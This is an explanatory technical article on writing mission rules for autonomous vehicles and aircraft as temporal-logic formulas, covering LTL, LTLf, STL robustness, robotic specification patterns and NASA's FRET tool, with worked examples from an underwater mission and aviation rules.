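# Formal and Knowledge-Based Mission Rules for Autonomous Systems, and How They Are Tested

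## What a mission rule is, and what it means to specify one formally

A mission rule is a statement of what an autonomous system must, may or must not do during a mission. For example, a survey submarine must return to its recovery point, and an unmanned aircraft must not taxi without clearance. People usually write such rules in ordinary language. A formal specification states one or more rules in a language with a mathematically exact meaning, so that a program can decide whether behaviour complies. Engineers use formal specifications to prove designs correct, monitor systems as they run, search simulations for failures and train controllers. Semi-formal specifications have a structure fixed by a restricted vocabulary or a template, but their meaning remains partly open.

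Much of the method comes from computer science. Temporal logic, a family of logics with operators such as "always" and "eventually", was first used to specify computer programs and later spread to robotics. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) recount this history in their overview of the field, *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*. They add that formal specification is still uncommon in industry, where carefully worded prose remains the norm. Its best-known uses are in systems whose failure would be too damaging to risk, and their examples of success include a driverless airport shuttle.

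### Autonomous systems and their missions

Definitions of an autonomous system differ in how much human involvement they allow. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues) describes a computational system that can decide or act "without human supervision or control". *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues) uses a looser definition, in which the system decides how to achieve goals that someone has delegated to it. By that definition, an autopilot is autonomous even with a pilot in the cockpit. The looser definition suits mission rules better because a mission rule is an instruction from someone.

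At its simplest, a mission is a set of tasks. Dghaym, Turnock and colleagues (2019) started from that definition in *Developing a Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, where they modelled a manager for squads of surface, underwater and aerial vehicles. They found the definition incomplete because they also had to ask whether all the vehicles must be present before a mission can start, and what must be true before it counts as complete.

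Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee of the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) describe a small mission with a fuller set of orders in their paper on keeping maritime robots under human supervision, published in the *IEEE Journal of Oceanic Engineering* in April 2018. An unmanned underwater vehicle searches Area A, takes an environmental sample there, searches Area B, meets a second vehicle in Area C and returns to its recovery position. The orders also specify which goal to attempt next if one fails. The NPS researchers wanted a human commander to be accountable for what the vehicle does, so the commander must be able to read the orders, and the vehicle must execute those same orders rather than a translation of them.

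Six constraints limit how the vehicle may pursue its goals. Three of them contain distances:

- The vehicle stays at least 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 m deep. This applies up to and including the meeting in Area C, and lapses on the way home.
- The vehicle must be able to detect surface contacts, such as ships and boats, within 5,000 m, throughout the mission.
- The vehicle keeps at least 1,000 m away from any surface contact it has detected.

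The remaining constraints require navigational accuracy "within acceptable limits", working safety equipment and, during the searches and the sampling, working mission systems.

### Traces and propositions

Checking whether the vehicle kept these rules requires a trace, which is a record of one run as a sequence of states or measurements over time. An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no statement about one moment of the run, such as "the vehicle is at least 20 m deep". Formal rules combine atomic propositions using "and", "or", "not" and words about time.

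Suppose that the vehicle is on its way to Area B and that its log contains these four (invented) readings:

| Minutes | Distance to lane | Depth | At least 1,000 m away? | At least 20 m deep? | Lane rule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 m | 5 m | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | 1,100 m | 12 m | yes | no | yes |
| 20 | 900 m | 18 m | no | no | no |
| 30 | 700 m | 24 m | no | yes | yes |

The vehicle was diving as it neared the lane but reached the required depth slightly too late. The rule requires at least one of the two propositions to be true at every moment, so the reading at 20 minutes makes the whole trace a violation. A human supervisor might overlook a shortfall of 2 m, but under a yes-or-no evaluation it breaks the rule as much as crossing the lane on the surface would.

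Mathematically, a property is the set P of all acceptable traces, or runs. If S is the set of all traces the system can produce, the system satisfies the property when S ⊆ P, meaning that every possible run is acceptable. The log above is in S but not in P, so it proves that the vehicle does not satisfy the property. A log without a bad reading would show only that one run was acceptable, since S has other members.

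A few requirements do not fit this scheme. A single trace is not enough to determine whether a robot took the shortest route, because the answer depends on the other routes it could have taken. Sogokon and colleagues give this as an example of a hyperproperty, a requirement on whole sets of traces.

### Kinds of rule

Mission rules come in several kinds, and the differences matter once a program has to check them. The examples below come from the NPS mission and the United Kingdom's *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007*.

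- Goal: the vehicle reaches its recovery position.
- Ordering: the sampling in Area A comes after the search of Area A.
- Invariant: at every moment that the lane rule covers, the vehicle is 1,000 m from the lane or 20 m deep.
- Deadline: the search of Area A ends, in success or failure, before a set time runs out.
- Permission: a glider overtaking another glider may pass on either side.
- Obligation: the commander of an aircraft gives way on learning that another aircraft is making an emergency landing.
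- Prohibition: an aircraft must not perform aerobatics over the congested area of a town.

These kinds of rule overlap. Goals, orderings, invariants and deadlines differ in how they relate to time, while permissions, obligations and prohibitions are deontic, meaning they concern what someone may or must do. A rule to stay at least 1,000 m from a detected ship is both an invariant and a prohibition on going closer.

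An invariant fails at an identifiable moment. It is harder to tell when a goal without a deadline has failed, because a vehicle that is still at sea may yet come home. No behaviour can violate a permission, so the glider permission matters only because it exempts gliders from another rule, the general duty to overtake on the right.

Requirements documents also mix rules with goals. Sogokon and colleagues describe hypothetical requirements for a spacecraft's attitude control, in which the craft must settle within five minutes "as a threshold" and two minutes "as an objective". Missing the objective is undesirable but does not violate the requirements, so a formal specification has to distinguish it from the threshold.

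### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification expresses what people meant, since a system can meet a flawed specification and still behave badly.

The contact rule in the NPS mission forbids the vehicle from coming within 1,000 m of a detected ship. A vehicle whose sensors have failed detects no ships, so it would obey the rule even while passing close under a ferry, and verification of that rule alone would succeed. The separate requirement to detect contacts within 5,000 m rules out this case, but it is awkward to check because it concerns an ability. If no ship came near during a mission, the log contains little evidence about whether the vehicle would have noticed one.

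Writing a rule formally often reveals such gaps. Dghaym and colleagues worked in Event-B, a modelling method whose tools require a proof that every event in a system preserves every invariant. Their mission manager was to start a mission only when the assigned vehicles had the minimum capabilities for its tasks, and they first wrote this as an invariant that holds for as long as the mission runs. This raised the question of whether a vehicle may leave its task before the mission is over, which the requirements document had not clearly settled. If it may, the invariant cannot hold throughout the mission, and the rule can only be a condition for starting. The people who run the missions have to decide which version is right, because a proof cannot settle it.

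### Why a rulebook is not yet a specification

Regulations for human operators are imprecise, which limits their use as mission rules. Sogokon and colleagues point out that replacing "pilot" with "autonomous system" throughout the rules for pilots would not make the text any more precise.

The Rules of the Air are the best-documented case. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues wanted evidence that the software controlling an unmanned aircraft would decide as a human pilot should, and they used the Rules as their standard of good piloting. The regulations contained around 15,000 words plus images, and the researchers formalised only three rules, partly because there were so many and partly because they found the text "neither precise nor unambiguous".

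For example, two aircraft must each turn right if they are approaching "head-on, or approximately so" and there is "a danger of collision", but the rule gives no distance, angle or closing speed for either phrase. The United Kingdom made new regulations in 2015, but the current rule, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, still does not define danger of collision. The same page defines overtaking as a faster aircraft approaching another from behind, on a line less than 70 degrees from the other's plane of symmetry. A program can compute that angle from two positions and a heading, but somebody must choose a threshold before it can compute danger.

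In their later work with simulation, Webster and colleagues wanted to prove that their aircraft keeps a safe distance from others. The relevant rule gives no minimum distance and only forbids flying so close as to create a danger of collision. They therefore borrowed a figure of 500 feet from a rule about low flying and assumed that it applied at all times. The assumption is reasonable, but the regulator did not set that figure for the collision rule.

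Other passages of the 2007 text depend on what a competent pilot would know or do. Certain duties apply near what the commander "knows, or ought reasonably to know" to be an aerodrome. Aircraft must take off and land into the wind, or as ground signals indicate, "unless good aviation practice demands otherwise". A reader needs a pilot's training to apply these phrases, and every reader could safely be assumed to have it.

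Rules can also conflict. One rule requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make its turns to the left, and another requires an aircraft that meets another head-on to turn right. Webster and colleagues chose these two rules because they can conflict, and in their first formal version the left-turn rule does not apply when another aircraft is approaching. They also represented every exception to the left-turn rule with one proposition, "told otherwise", but the exceptions in the regulation differ. Ground signals can change the direction of turns, whereas air traffic control can lift the whole rule, including the duty to follow or keep clear of the landing pattern. This difference hardly matters for a study of turns, but a check of landing patterns would need to account for it.

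The hardest cases are those in which a good pilot would break the written rule. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on, where the rule is to turn right, but the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing because it is about to turn left. A right turn would put both aircraft on the same side, so a sensible pilot also turns left. Pilots call this judgement airmanship. Webster and colleagues conclude that many rules contain an unwritten "unless" for cases in which obedience would probably cause serious trouble. The UK military's *RA2307 Issue 10* states one such exception explicitly, saying that pilots who meet head-on should turn right unless that would make their flight paths cross. In a later study, the Webster group derived 15 airmanship requirements from interviews with experts, in addition to the rules they took from the regulations.

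In road law, the driver's duty of "reasonable care" also has no number attached. The company Mobileye proposed a mathematical interpretation of it for automated cars. Sogokon and colleagues report that critics objected to this interpretation because it aims to ensure that the car does not cause accidents, when it should aim to avoid accidents altogether. Formalising the duty revealed a disagreement about what is owed to other road users.

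The rulebooks can still be useful sources. For example, the 2007 regulations limit aircraft below flight level 100, roughly 10,000 feet, to 250 knots. Apart from its seven exceptions, that rule is already nearly a formula, and Webster's group judged quite a number of the Rules to be similarly straightforward.

### From source text to verdict

Several translations separate a sentence in a set of orders from a judgement on a run. In the NPS mission, the source text is the order to keep 1,000 m from detected ships. The formal rule is that at every moment, if the vehicle has detected a contact, the distance to that contact is at least 1,000 m. Its propositions are "contact detected" and "distance at least 1,000 m", and software works out their truth from measurements, that is, from sensor readings and position estimates. The verdict is that the run kept the rule or violated it. Something can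 go wrong at every point:

1. Source text: the people who wrote it may have left a term open, as with navigational accuracy "within acceptable limits".
2. Formal rule: its exact meaning may differ from the intended one, as when the head-on rule loses its condition about danger and the aircraft has to turn right for every approaching object.
3. Propositions: one yes-or-no statement may lump together situations that call for different behaviour.
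4. Measurements: a sensor may miss a ship, or a navigation error of 200 m may turn a true distance of 900 m into a recorded 1,100 m.
5. Verdict: it may be correct for the log or model that somebody checked and still be wrong about the vehicle at sea.

Some researchers deliberately write rules about the software's beliefs, meaning the information it holds about the world, rather than about the world itself. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster state the head-on rule as a requirement that whenever the software believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right. An aircraft that hits something it never sensed has not broken this rule. They argue that nobody can model the real world perfectly, and that people judge human pilots in much the same way, by whether they made the safest decision the available information allowed.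 Their proof therefore covers the software's decisions but not the effects of those decisions. Determining how accurate the beliefs are takes a separate analysis of the sensors and the conditions in which they work.

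## Temporal logic: writing rules about order and time as formulas

Most of the underwater mission's rules contain a word about time, such as "after", "until" or "at every moment". Temporal logics replace such words with operators that have exact meanings. Amir Pnueli introduced the best known of them, linear temporal logic (LTL), to computer science in 1977 as a language for specifying programs that keep running and reacting to their surroundings. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) calls its arrival a turning point in verification, because it moved attention to what a system does over time.

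### Linear temporal logic

In LTL, the moments of a trace have the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The numbers give only the order, so moment 5 may follow moment 4 by a second or by an hour. The grammar is short:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A formula is either an atomic proposition p or a combination of smaller formulas using "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "next" (X) or "until" (U). "And" (∧) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations, and so are "eventually" (F) and "always" (G). The temporal operators have these meanings:

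- X φ is true at moment i if φ is true at moment i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at moment i if ψ is true at some moment j, at or after i, and φ is true at every moment from i up to but not including j.
- F φ abbreviates "true U φ". It means that φ is true now or at some later moment.
- G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. It means that φ is true now and at every later moment.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. Four rules of the mission then look like this:

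| Operator | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Next | After a successful search of Area A, the next task is sampling | G(search succeeded → X sampling) |
| Until | No sampling before the search of Area A is complete | ¬sampling U searched |
| Always | Until the meeting is over, the vehicle is 1,000 m from the lane or 20 m deep | G(outbound → (far ∨ deep)) |
| Eventually | The vehicle reaches its recovery position | F home |

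The formula with "next" suits a log that has one entry per task. If the log had an entry every second, the vehicle would still be moving to its sampling position at the next entry, so the formula would be false even for a good run.

Rules about order are easy to get wrong. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some point and in the office at that point or later. But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. The paper adds ¬office U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has reached the kitchen. Similarly, F(searched ∧ F sampling) would allow the underwater vehicle to take one sample too early as long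 as it took another after the search.

The "until" formula can also be too strict, because it requires its second part to come true. If the search of Area A fails and the vehicle comes home without a sample, it has not sampled too early, but it still violates ¬sampling U searched because "searched" never became true. If the commander wants only to forbid early sampling, the right formula is (¬sampling U searched) ∨ G ¬sampling, which logicians call "weak until".

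### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every trace that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The lane rule is a safety property because once the vehicle has crossed the lane at a depth of 5 m, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. An example is F home, a goal without a deadline.

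A tester can tell from a finite log that a vehicle broke a safety rule, but not that it broke a liveness rule if the mission could continue forever. The rule ¬sampling U searched combines a safety rule, the weak version that forbids sampling before the search is complete, with the liveness rule F searched. Adding a deadline to a liveness rule, as in "home within six hours", turns it into a safety rule.

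### Missions that end

The original semantics of LTL assumes infinite traces, which suits an operating system but not a submarine whose mission ends in the evening. LTLf keeps the same grammar but evaluates formulas on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* defines it so that "always" means "until the end of the trace" and "eventually" means "before the trace ends". X φ is true only if there is a next moment and φ is true then, so at the last moment it is false for every φ.

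This small change can make a reasonable rule impossible to obey. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, give the formula

p ∧ G(p → (X ¬p ∧ X X p)).

Let p mean "the sonar is on". The formula requires the sonar to be on at moment 0. Whenever it is on, it must be off at the next moment and on again at the moment after that. An infinite trace that alternates on, off, on, off satisfies the formula. No finite trace does, because every moment with the sonar on requires another one two steps later. Missions are finite, so if an engineer copied this formula from an LTL textbook into a mission specification, every mission would violate it.

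Rewriting the formula as p ∧ G(p → (¬X p ∧ ¬X X ¬p)) fixes it, because its requirements then apply only if the trace continues. Here ¬X p means that either the trace ends here or the sonar is off at the next moment. The two versions are equivalent on infinite traces, so the difference is easy to overlook.

Other formulas stay satisfiable on finite traces but become much weaker. On an infinite trace, G F fix means that the vehicle never stops taking navigation fixes. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that there is a fix at the last moment. A vehicle that navigated all day without a fix and took one on arrival would satisfy it. F G fix, which on an infinite trace means that from some point on there is a fix at every moment, reduces to the same condition. Combining the operators through "if … then" avoids this weakening. For example, G(contact → F reported) still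 means that a report follows every contact before the mission ends.

Many formulas have the same meaning in LTL and LTLf. Saha and colleagues prepared four published collections of English sentences and LTL formulas for use with LTLf. They removed only 18 pairs (5.7%), including pairs whose formulas were wrong or trivially true or false. However, the sentences in one collection averaged only nine words, so more elaborate rules may cause problems more often.

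Finite traces also simplify the software. Tools can compile an LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one moment at a time and ends in an accepting or rejecting state. LTL formulas need Büchi automata, which accept or reject a trace based on what happens infinitely often. Checking whether a formula is satisfiable is equally hard in the worst case for both logics (PSPACE-complete). Engineers who have only LTL tools can add a proposition, running, that is true until the mission ends and false from then on. F home then becomes F(running ∧ home).

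LTLf cannot express some kinds of counting that a mission might require. Suppose a vehicle searches an area in parallel legs and its log has one entry per leg. An even number of legs brings the vehicle back to the side where it started, but no LTLf formula expresses "the trace has an even number of entries". De Giacomo and Vardi therefore propose a richer logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions (the patterns programmers use to search text) to the temporal operators. Its satisfiability problem is still PSPACE-complete.

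### Deadlines and measurements

In LTL and LTLf, "eventually" sets no deadline, and neither logic has a clock. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds a time interval to each temporal operator. If the unit is minutes, `F[0,60] search ended` means that the search ends within an hour, whether or not it succeeds. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) treats LTL as the part of MTL in which every interval runs from zero to infinity.

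Adding an interval corrects the navigation rule. G F[0,30] fix requires a fix within 30 minutes after every moment, but this again causes a problem at the end of the mission. Fainekos and Pappas cut off each interval where the recorded time ends, so ten minutes before the end the vehicle has only ten minutes to take its next fix, and at the last moment it must take one immediately. For a 240-minute mission, G[0,210] F[0,30] fix removes this unintended requirement by applying "always" only to the first 210 minutes.

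Every interval in that version has an upper limit. In *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025) accept the same restriction so that a program can check whether a set of rules is consistent. They argue that the restriction matters little in practice if the longest interval covers the real operation, such as a drone's mission. Mission-time LTL, a variant of MTL with bounded intervals and whole-number time steps, is based on the same idea.

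Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, also brings measurements into the formula. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the list of measured values. "At least 20 m deep" becomes depth − 20 ≥ 0, and the lane rule for the outbound part of the mission becomes

G(distance − 1000 ≥ 0 ∨ depth − 20 ≥ 0).

The thresholds are now visible in the formula. In LTL, they lie hidden in the definitions of "far" and "deep".

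### Robustness: how nearly a run breaks a rule

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how large a violation is or how fragile a success is. Fainekos and Pappas illustrate the second point with two signals that satisfy the same rule: if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal satisfies the rule comfortably, but the other satisfies it so narrowly that adding a little noise makes it fail.

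They define the robustness degree of a trace as its distance from the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. The degree is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. Computing this distance directly is usually impractical because it involves the set of all satisfying traces. They therefore give a recursive estimate, which starts from the measurements and works outwards through the formula. Donzé and Maler restate it for STL. If ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t, and t + I is the interval I counted from t, the rules are:

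| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the value of f(x) at time t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G over I, φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for any t′ in t + I |
| F over I, φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for any t′ in t + I |
| φ U over I, ψ | for each t′ in t + I, take the smallest of ρ(ψ, t′) and all values of ρ(φ, t″) with t ≤ t″ < t′; the result is the largest of these |

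"And" takes the smaller number because a conjunction is only as safe as its weaker half. "Always" extends "and" over time, and "eventually" extends "or". On continuous time, the smallest and largest values become an infimum and a supremum, limits that the signal may approach without reaching. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, give an algorithm that computes these values in time that grows linearly with the size of the signal.

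### A worked example

Suppose the vehicle's log for part of its outbound journey has three entries. For each entry, the table gives the margins for distance and depth, first in metres and then as a fraction of the threshold. The better margin counts because the rule joins the two conditions with "or".

| Moment | Distance, depth | Margins in metres | Better | Margins ÷ thresholds | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
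| 1 | 1,200 m, 5 m | 200, −15 | 200 | 0.2, −0.75 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 900 m, 25 m | −100, 5 | 5 | −0.1, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 950 m, 18 m | −50, −2 | −2 | −0.05, −0.1 | −0.05 |

The values at the three moments are 200, 5 and −2 m. "Always" takes the smallest, so the robustness is −2 m. The vehicle broke the rule at the third moment. It was then closest to meeting the depth condition, which it missed by 2 m.

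Dividing each margin by its threshold gives a robustness of −0.05. This is still negative, so the verdict does not change. But by this measure the vehicle came closest to meeting the rule through distance, where it was 5% short, rather than through depth, where it was 10% short. The first of the two good moments is far safer than the second in metres, but slightly less safe as a fraction of the threshold.

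Both calculations are correct. STL permits any function f whose sign gives the right truth value, and multiplying f by a positive constant changes the robustness without changing the verdict. Taking the larger of two margins therefore depends on how they are scaled relative to each other. The first calculation counts one metre of depth as one metre of distance, and the second counts it as 50. At the third moment, the two options are equally close if a metre of depth counts as 25 metres of distance, and the distance option is closer if it counts as more. The problem is more obvious when a rule combines metres with knots or degrees, but it can also arise when the units are the same, as they are here. Somebody who knows the vehicle and the sea has to choose the scale. The choice matters most where software uses robustness to guide a search for failures or as a reward in training.

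Fainekos and Pappas make this choice explicit in a different way, by measuring how far a point lies from the boundary of the set where a proposition is true. Rewriting depth − 20 ≥ 0 as 2 × depth − 40 ≥ 0 doubles the number under the STL definition but doesn't change theirs, because the set stays the same. In their definition, the metric, which is the rule for measuring the distance between two states, sets the scale.

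### What the number guarantees

If the robustness r is not zero, any trace whose margins all differ from the original's by less than |r| gets the same verdict. In the example, r is −2 m. If the depth sensor and the position estimate are both accurate to within 1 m, the vehicle certainly broke the rule, but if the depth sensor can be wrong by 3 m, the vehicle may have been deep enough. In Fainekos and Pappas's definition, a robustness of exactly zero does not determine the verdict, because the trace lies on the boundary and the value is zero whether or not the boundary counts as inside.

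The recursive estimate can be smaller in magnitude than the true distance. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under a rule that it must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule. The recursion calculates a margin of 1 for each range and returns 1. This error is on the cautious side, so the guarantee still holds, but a low score does not always mean that the signal came close to breaking the rule.

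Gaps between readings are a more practical concern. If the log ended after the second moment, its robustness would be 5, but a vehicle that can rise by more than 5 m and dive again between two readings might have broken the rule unseen. Fainekos and Pappas prove that a verdict on the readings also holds for the continuous signal if the sampling and the timing of the rule meet certain conditions. The main condition is that the signal cannot move further between readings than the robustness allows.

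Robustness in this sense also does not account for lateness. Suppose a vehicle must come within 500 m of its partner within an hour. One vehicle makes its closest approach, 100 m, after ten minutes, and another makes the same approach after 59 minutes. Both score 400, although a two-minute delay would make the second fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing the verdict. They also combine the two measures, since requiring a larger margin in space usually leaves a smaller margin in time.

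The original recursive definition of robustness remains in use. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) includes a proof that robustness is Lipschitz continuous when the functions in the formula's inequalities are. A change to a trace therefore changes its robustness by at most a proportional amount. A yes-or-no verdict lacks this property because a change of one centimetre can reverse it.

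### What needs another logic

LTL, MTL and STL formulas all describe one run at a time, and this limits which mission rules they can express directly.

"The vehicle returns home with a probability of at least 99%" is a statement about a set of runs, because any single run either reaches home or does not. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator for such statements, and the rule becomes P≥0.99(F home). STL, which is used for rules about measurements, also has probabilistic versions. *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) cites a 2016 version for safe control under uncertainty.

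**Branching choices.** A commander may want the vehicle to always have a way home, even if the vehicle does not use it. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that linear-time logics describe the runs that happen and cannot express that an action is possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds "on all paths" (∀) and "on some path" (∃), so the rule becomes ∀G ∃F home. Few robotics specifications use CTL. Menghi and colleagues collected 1,229 mission specifications in LTL and only 22 in CTL, although their software can produce both.

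Hyperproperties, such as having taken the fastest route, need a logic that can compare runs. HyperLTL names runs, which it calls traces, so one formula can refer to several at once. The formula ∃π ∀π′ (¬home in π′ U home in π) means that there is a run π such that no run gets home before π does.

An engineer can write an exception into a temporal formula as a condition, as in G(¬emergency → rule), but must list every exception in advance and revise the formula for each new one. Defeasible deontic logic instead keeps the rule and its exceptions as separate statements, with priorities between them. Writing exceptions as conditions is still feasible for some real laws. Saha and colleagues used language models to translate Virginia's driving code into LTLf, exceptions included, and 89 of the 106 laws they reviewed met a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct translation.

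## Getting from written rules to formulas: templates, structured English and language models

Most people who write mission orders do not know temporal logic, and even experts make mistakes like the one about the kitchen and the office. An engineer can get a formula more easily by filling in a template, writing the rule in a restricted form of English that a program converts, or giving the original text to a language model.

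### Specification patterns

A specification pattern is a template formula for a kind of rule that engineers often need, with a description of when to use it. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published an early collection for software in 1999, and other researchers later added patterns for deadlines and probabilities. None of these collections dealt with robots, so Menghi and colleagues built a catalogue for mobile robots.

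They went through papers from 2013 to 2017 in four leading robotics journals and conferences and extracted 245 mission requirements written in ordinary language. Two of the researchers labelled the requirements with keywords. They merged keywords that posed the same problem, such as "visit" and "reach", and dropped those that only named an action, such as "balance". The catalogue has 22 patterns:

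- Ten movement patterns cover visiting places and patrolling them repeatedly.
- Six avoidance patterns keep a robot out of a place or restrict how often it goes there.
- Six trigger patterns make a robot react to an event or wait for one.

Some patterns differ in ways that ordinary sentences tend to blur. For two places A and B, three of the movement patterns are:

| Pattern | Formula | A run that it still allows |
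|---|---|---|
| Visit | F A ∧ F B | B, then A |
| Sequenced Visit | F(A ∧ F B) | B, then A, then B |
| Ordered Visit | F(A ∧ F B) ∧ (¬B U A) | A, then elsewhere, then A, then B |

A fourth pattern, Strict Ordered Visit, also forbids going back to A before reaching B.

In the underwater mission, the vehicle goes to Area A, Area B and Area C in that order. Ordered Visit gives

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F C)) ∧ (¬B U A) ∧ (¬C U B).

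The template fixes the temporal operators, but the engineer still has to decide what A, B and C stand for. If A means "the vehicle is in Area A", cutting across a corner of the area counts as a visit. If A means "the search of Area A has succeeded", a vehicle violates the formula when it fails to complete the search and moves on to its next goal, even though its orders allow this. "The search of Area A has ended, in success or failure" fits the orders better.

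The spacing of the log entries also affects whether a formula holds. The pattern for patrolling in strict order includes the condition G(A → X(¬A U B)), which forbids a second visit to A before the next visit to B. If the log has an entry every second, a vehicle that spends two seconds in Area A breaks this condition. The catalogue therefore includes a variation, G((A ∧ X ¬A) → X(¬A U B)), which applies only when the vehicle leaves the area.

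Menghi and colleagues checked the templates by inspecting the corresponding automata. They also combined patterns into ten missions, generated plans for these missions in 12 random building layouts, and checked the plans in a simulator. With Bosch and PAL Robotics, they defined five scenarios, such as checking supermarket shelves for missing items, and real robots carried out the resulting plans.

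They report that the patterns can produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing formulas (92%). This figure somewhat overstates the original catalogue's coverage because it includes 127 statements about a system's starting state, which contain no temporal operator, and 442 formulas that matched only after the researchers added variants of the trigger patterns.

In their most informative experiment, two of the researchers independently chose patterns for 436 requirements written in ordinary language. At least one researcher judged 66 impossible to express, and 102 of the others were ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 expressible and clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of these (42%). Templates prevent mistakes inside the formula, but these two researchers, who had helped write the catalogue, often disagreed about which template to use.

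### What space missions needed

Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, tried the patterns on 116 requirements they collected from publications about space robotics missions, such as the Mars rover Perseverance and Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. Later work had by then extended the catalogue to 28 patterns, but only 41 of the requirements fitted an existing pattern unchanged. Another 52 needed a variant, often because the rule applied only in one of the system's operating modes.

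The researchers added five patterns, which cover 18 more requirements. The most common describes phases of a mission, in which the end of one phase starts the next. Two concern communication, one for transmitting data while a connection lasts and the other for reconnecting after losing it. The last two keep a robot inside a perimeter or outside a forbidden zone.

The keep-out pattern, G(a → ¬zone), where a is an action such as moving, is weaker than Menghi's Future Avoidance pattern, G(a → G ¬zone). By the usual definition, "always" (G) includes the present moment, so Future Avoidance keeps the robot out of the zone from the moment a is true until the end of the run. Etumi and colleagues describe the keep-out pattern as stricter because they read Future Avoidance as allowing the robot to be in the zone at the moment a is true. Their pattern is probably still the right choice for Astrobee,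 since a zone may be closed only for a time, but it is weaker than they intended.

Five experts from universities, industry and space organisations reviewed the new patterns. Almost all pointed out that none of the patterns dealt with failures and recovery. A satellite that cannot reconnect should eventually stop trying, save power and perhaps turn towards the sun, but the reconnection pattern lets it keep trying forever. The experts also wanted time limits, such as how long a robot may stay in a forbidden zone. Several wanted quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), because a rule such as "every robot in the swarm stays in contact with every other" is clumsy to write without them.

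### Structured English: NASA's FRET

The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source program from NASA's Ames Research Center, lets engineers write rules in a restricted English called FRETish. A FRETish sentence has up to five main fields, plus the fixed word "shall":

| Field | What it states | Example | If left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | the part of the run in which the rule applies | in outbound mode | the whole run |
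| Condition | what brings the rule into effect | whenever contact | no condition |
| Component | the system that must comply | Vehicle | not allowed |
| Timing | when the response must be true | always, immediately, within 10 minutes | eventually |
| Response | what must be true | satisfy depth >= 20 | not allowed |

The lane rule becomes "in outbound mode Vehicle shall always satisfy lane_distance >= 1000 | depth >= 20", where the vertical bar means "or". Without "always", the timing defaults to "eventually", and a vehicle would comply by being far enough away or deep enough at a single moment of the outbound journey.

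To convert a sentence, FRET first identifies the option in each field. The original language had eight scopes, two condition options (none or a trigger) and ten timings, which gives 160 combinations. FRET stores a formula for each combination and fills in the matching one with the names and thresholds from the sentence. An algorithm built these formulas in advance, starting with the timing and then adding the condition and the scope.

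The contact rule shows the steps: "whenever contact Vehicle shall immediately satisfy distance >= 1000".

1. The timing "immediately" gives distance ≥ 1000.
2. The condition "whenever contact" gives G(contact → distance ≥ 1000).
3. The sentence has no scope, so the formula needs no further restriction.

If the writer chooses "upon" instead of "whenever", the formula is

G((¬contact ∧ X contact) → X(distance ≥ 1000)) ∧ (contact → distance ≥ 1000).

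This version checks the distance only each time a contact first appears, and at the start of the run if there is already a contact. A vehicle that detects a ferry at 3,000 m and then approaches to 300 m would satisfy it. The two sentences sound almost the same in English, and professionals can confuse them. Etumi and colleagues first wrote their phase pattern with "whenever" and changed it to "upon" after discussing it with the experts.

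### Adding probabilities

*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) introduced "whenever" and an optional field for probability, raising the number of combinations from 160 to 560. The output is in PCTL*, an extension of PCTL whose probability operator can contain any LTL formula.

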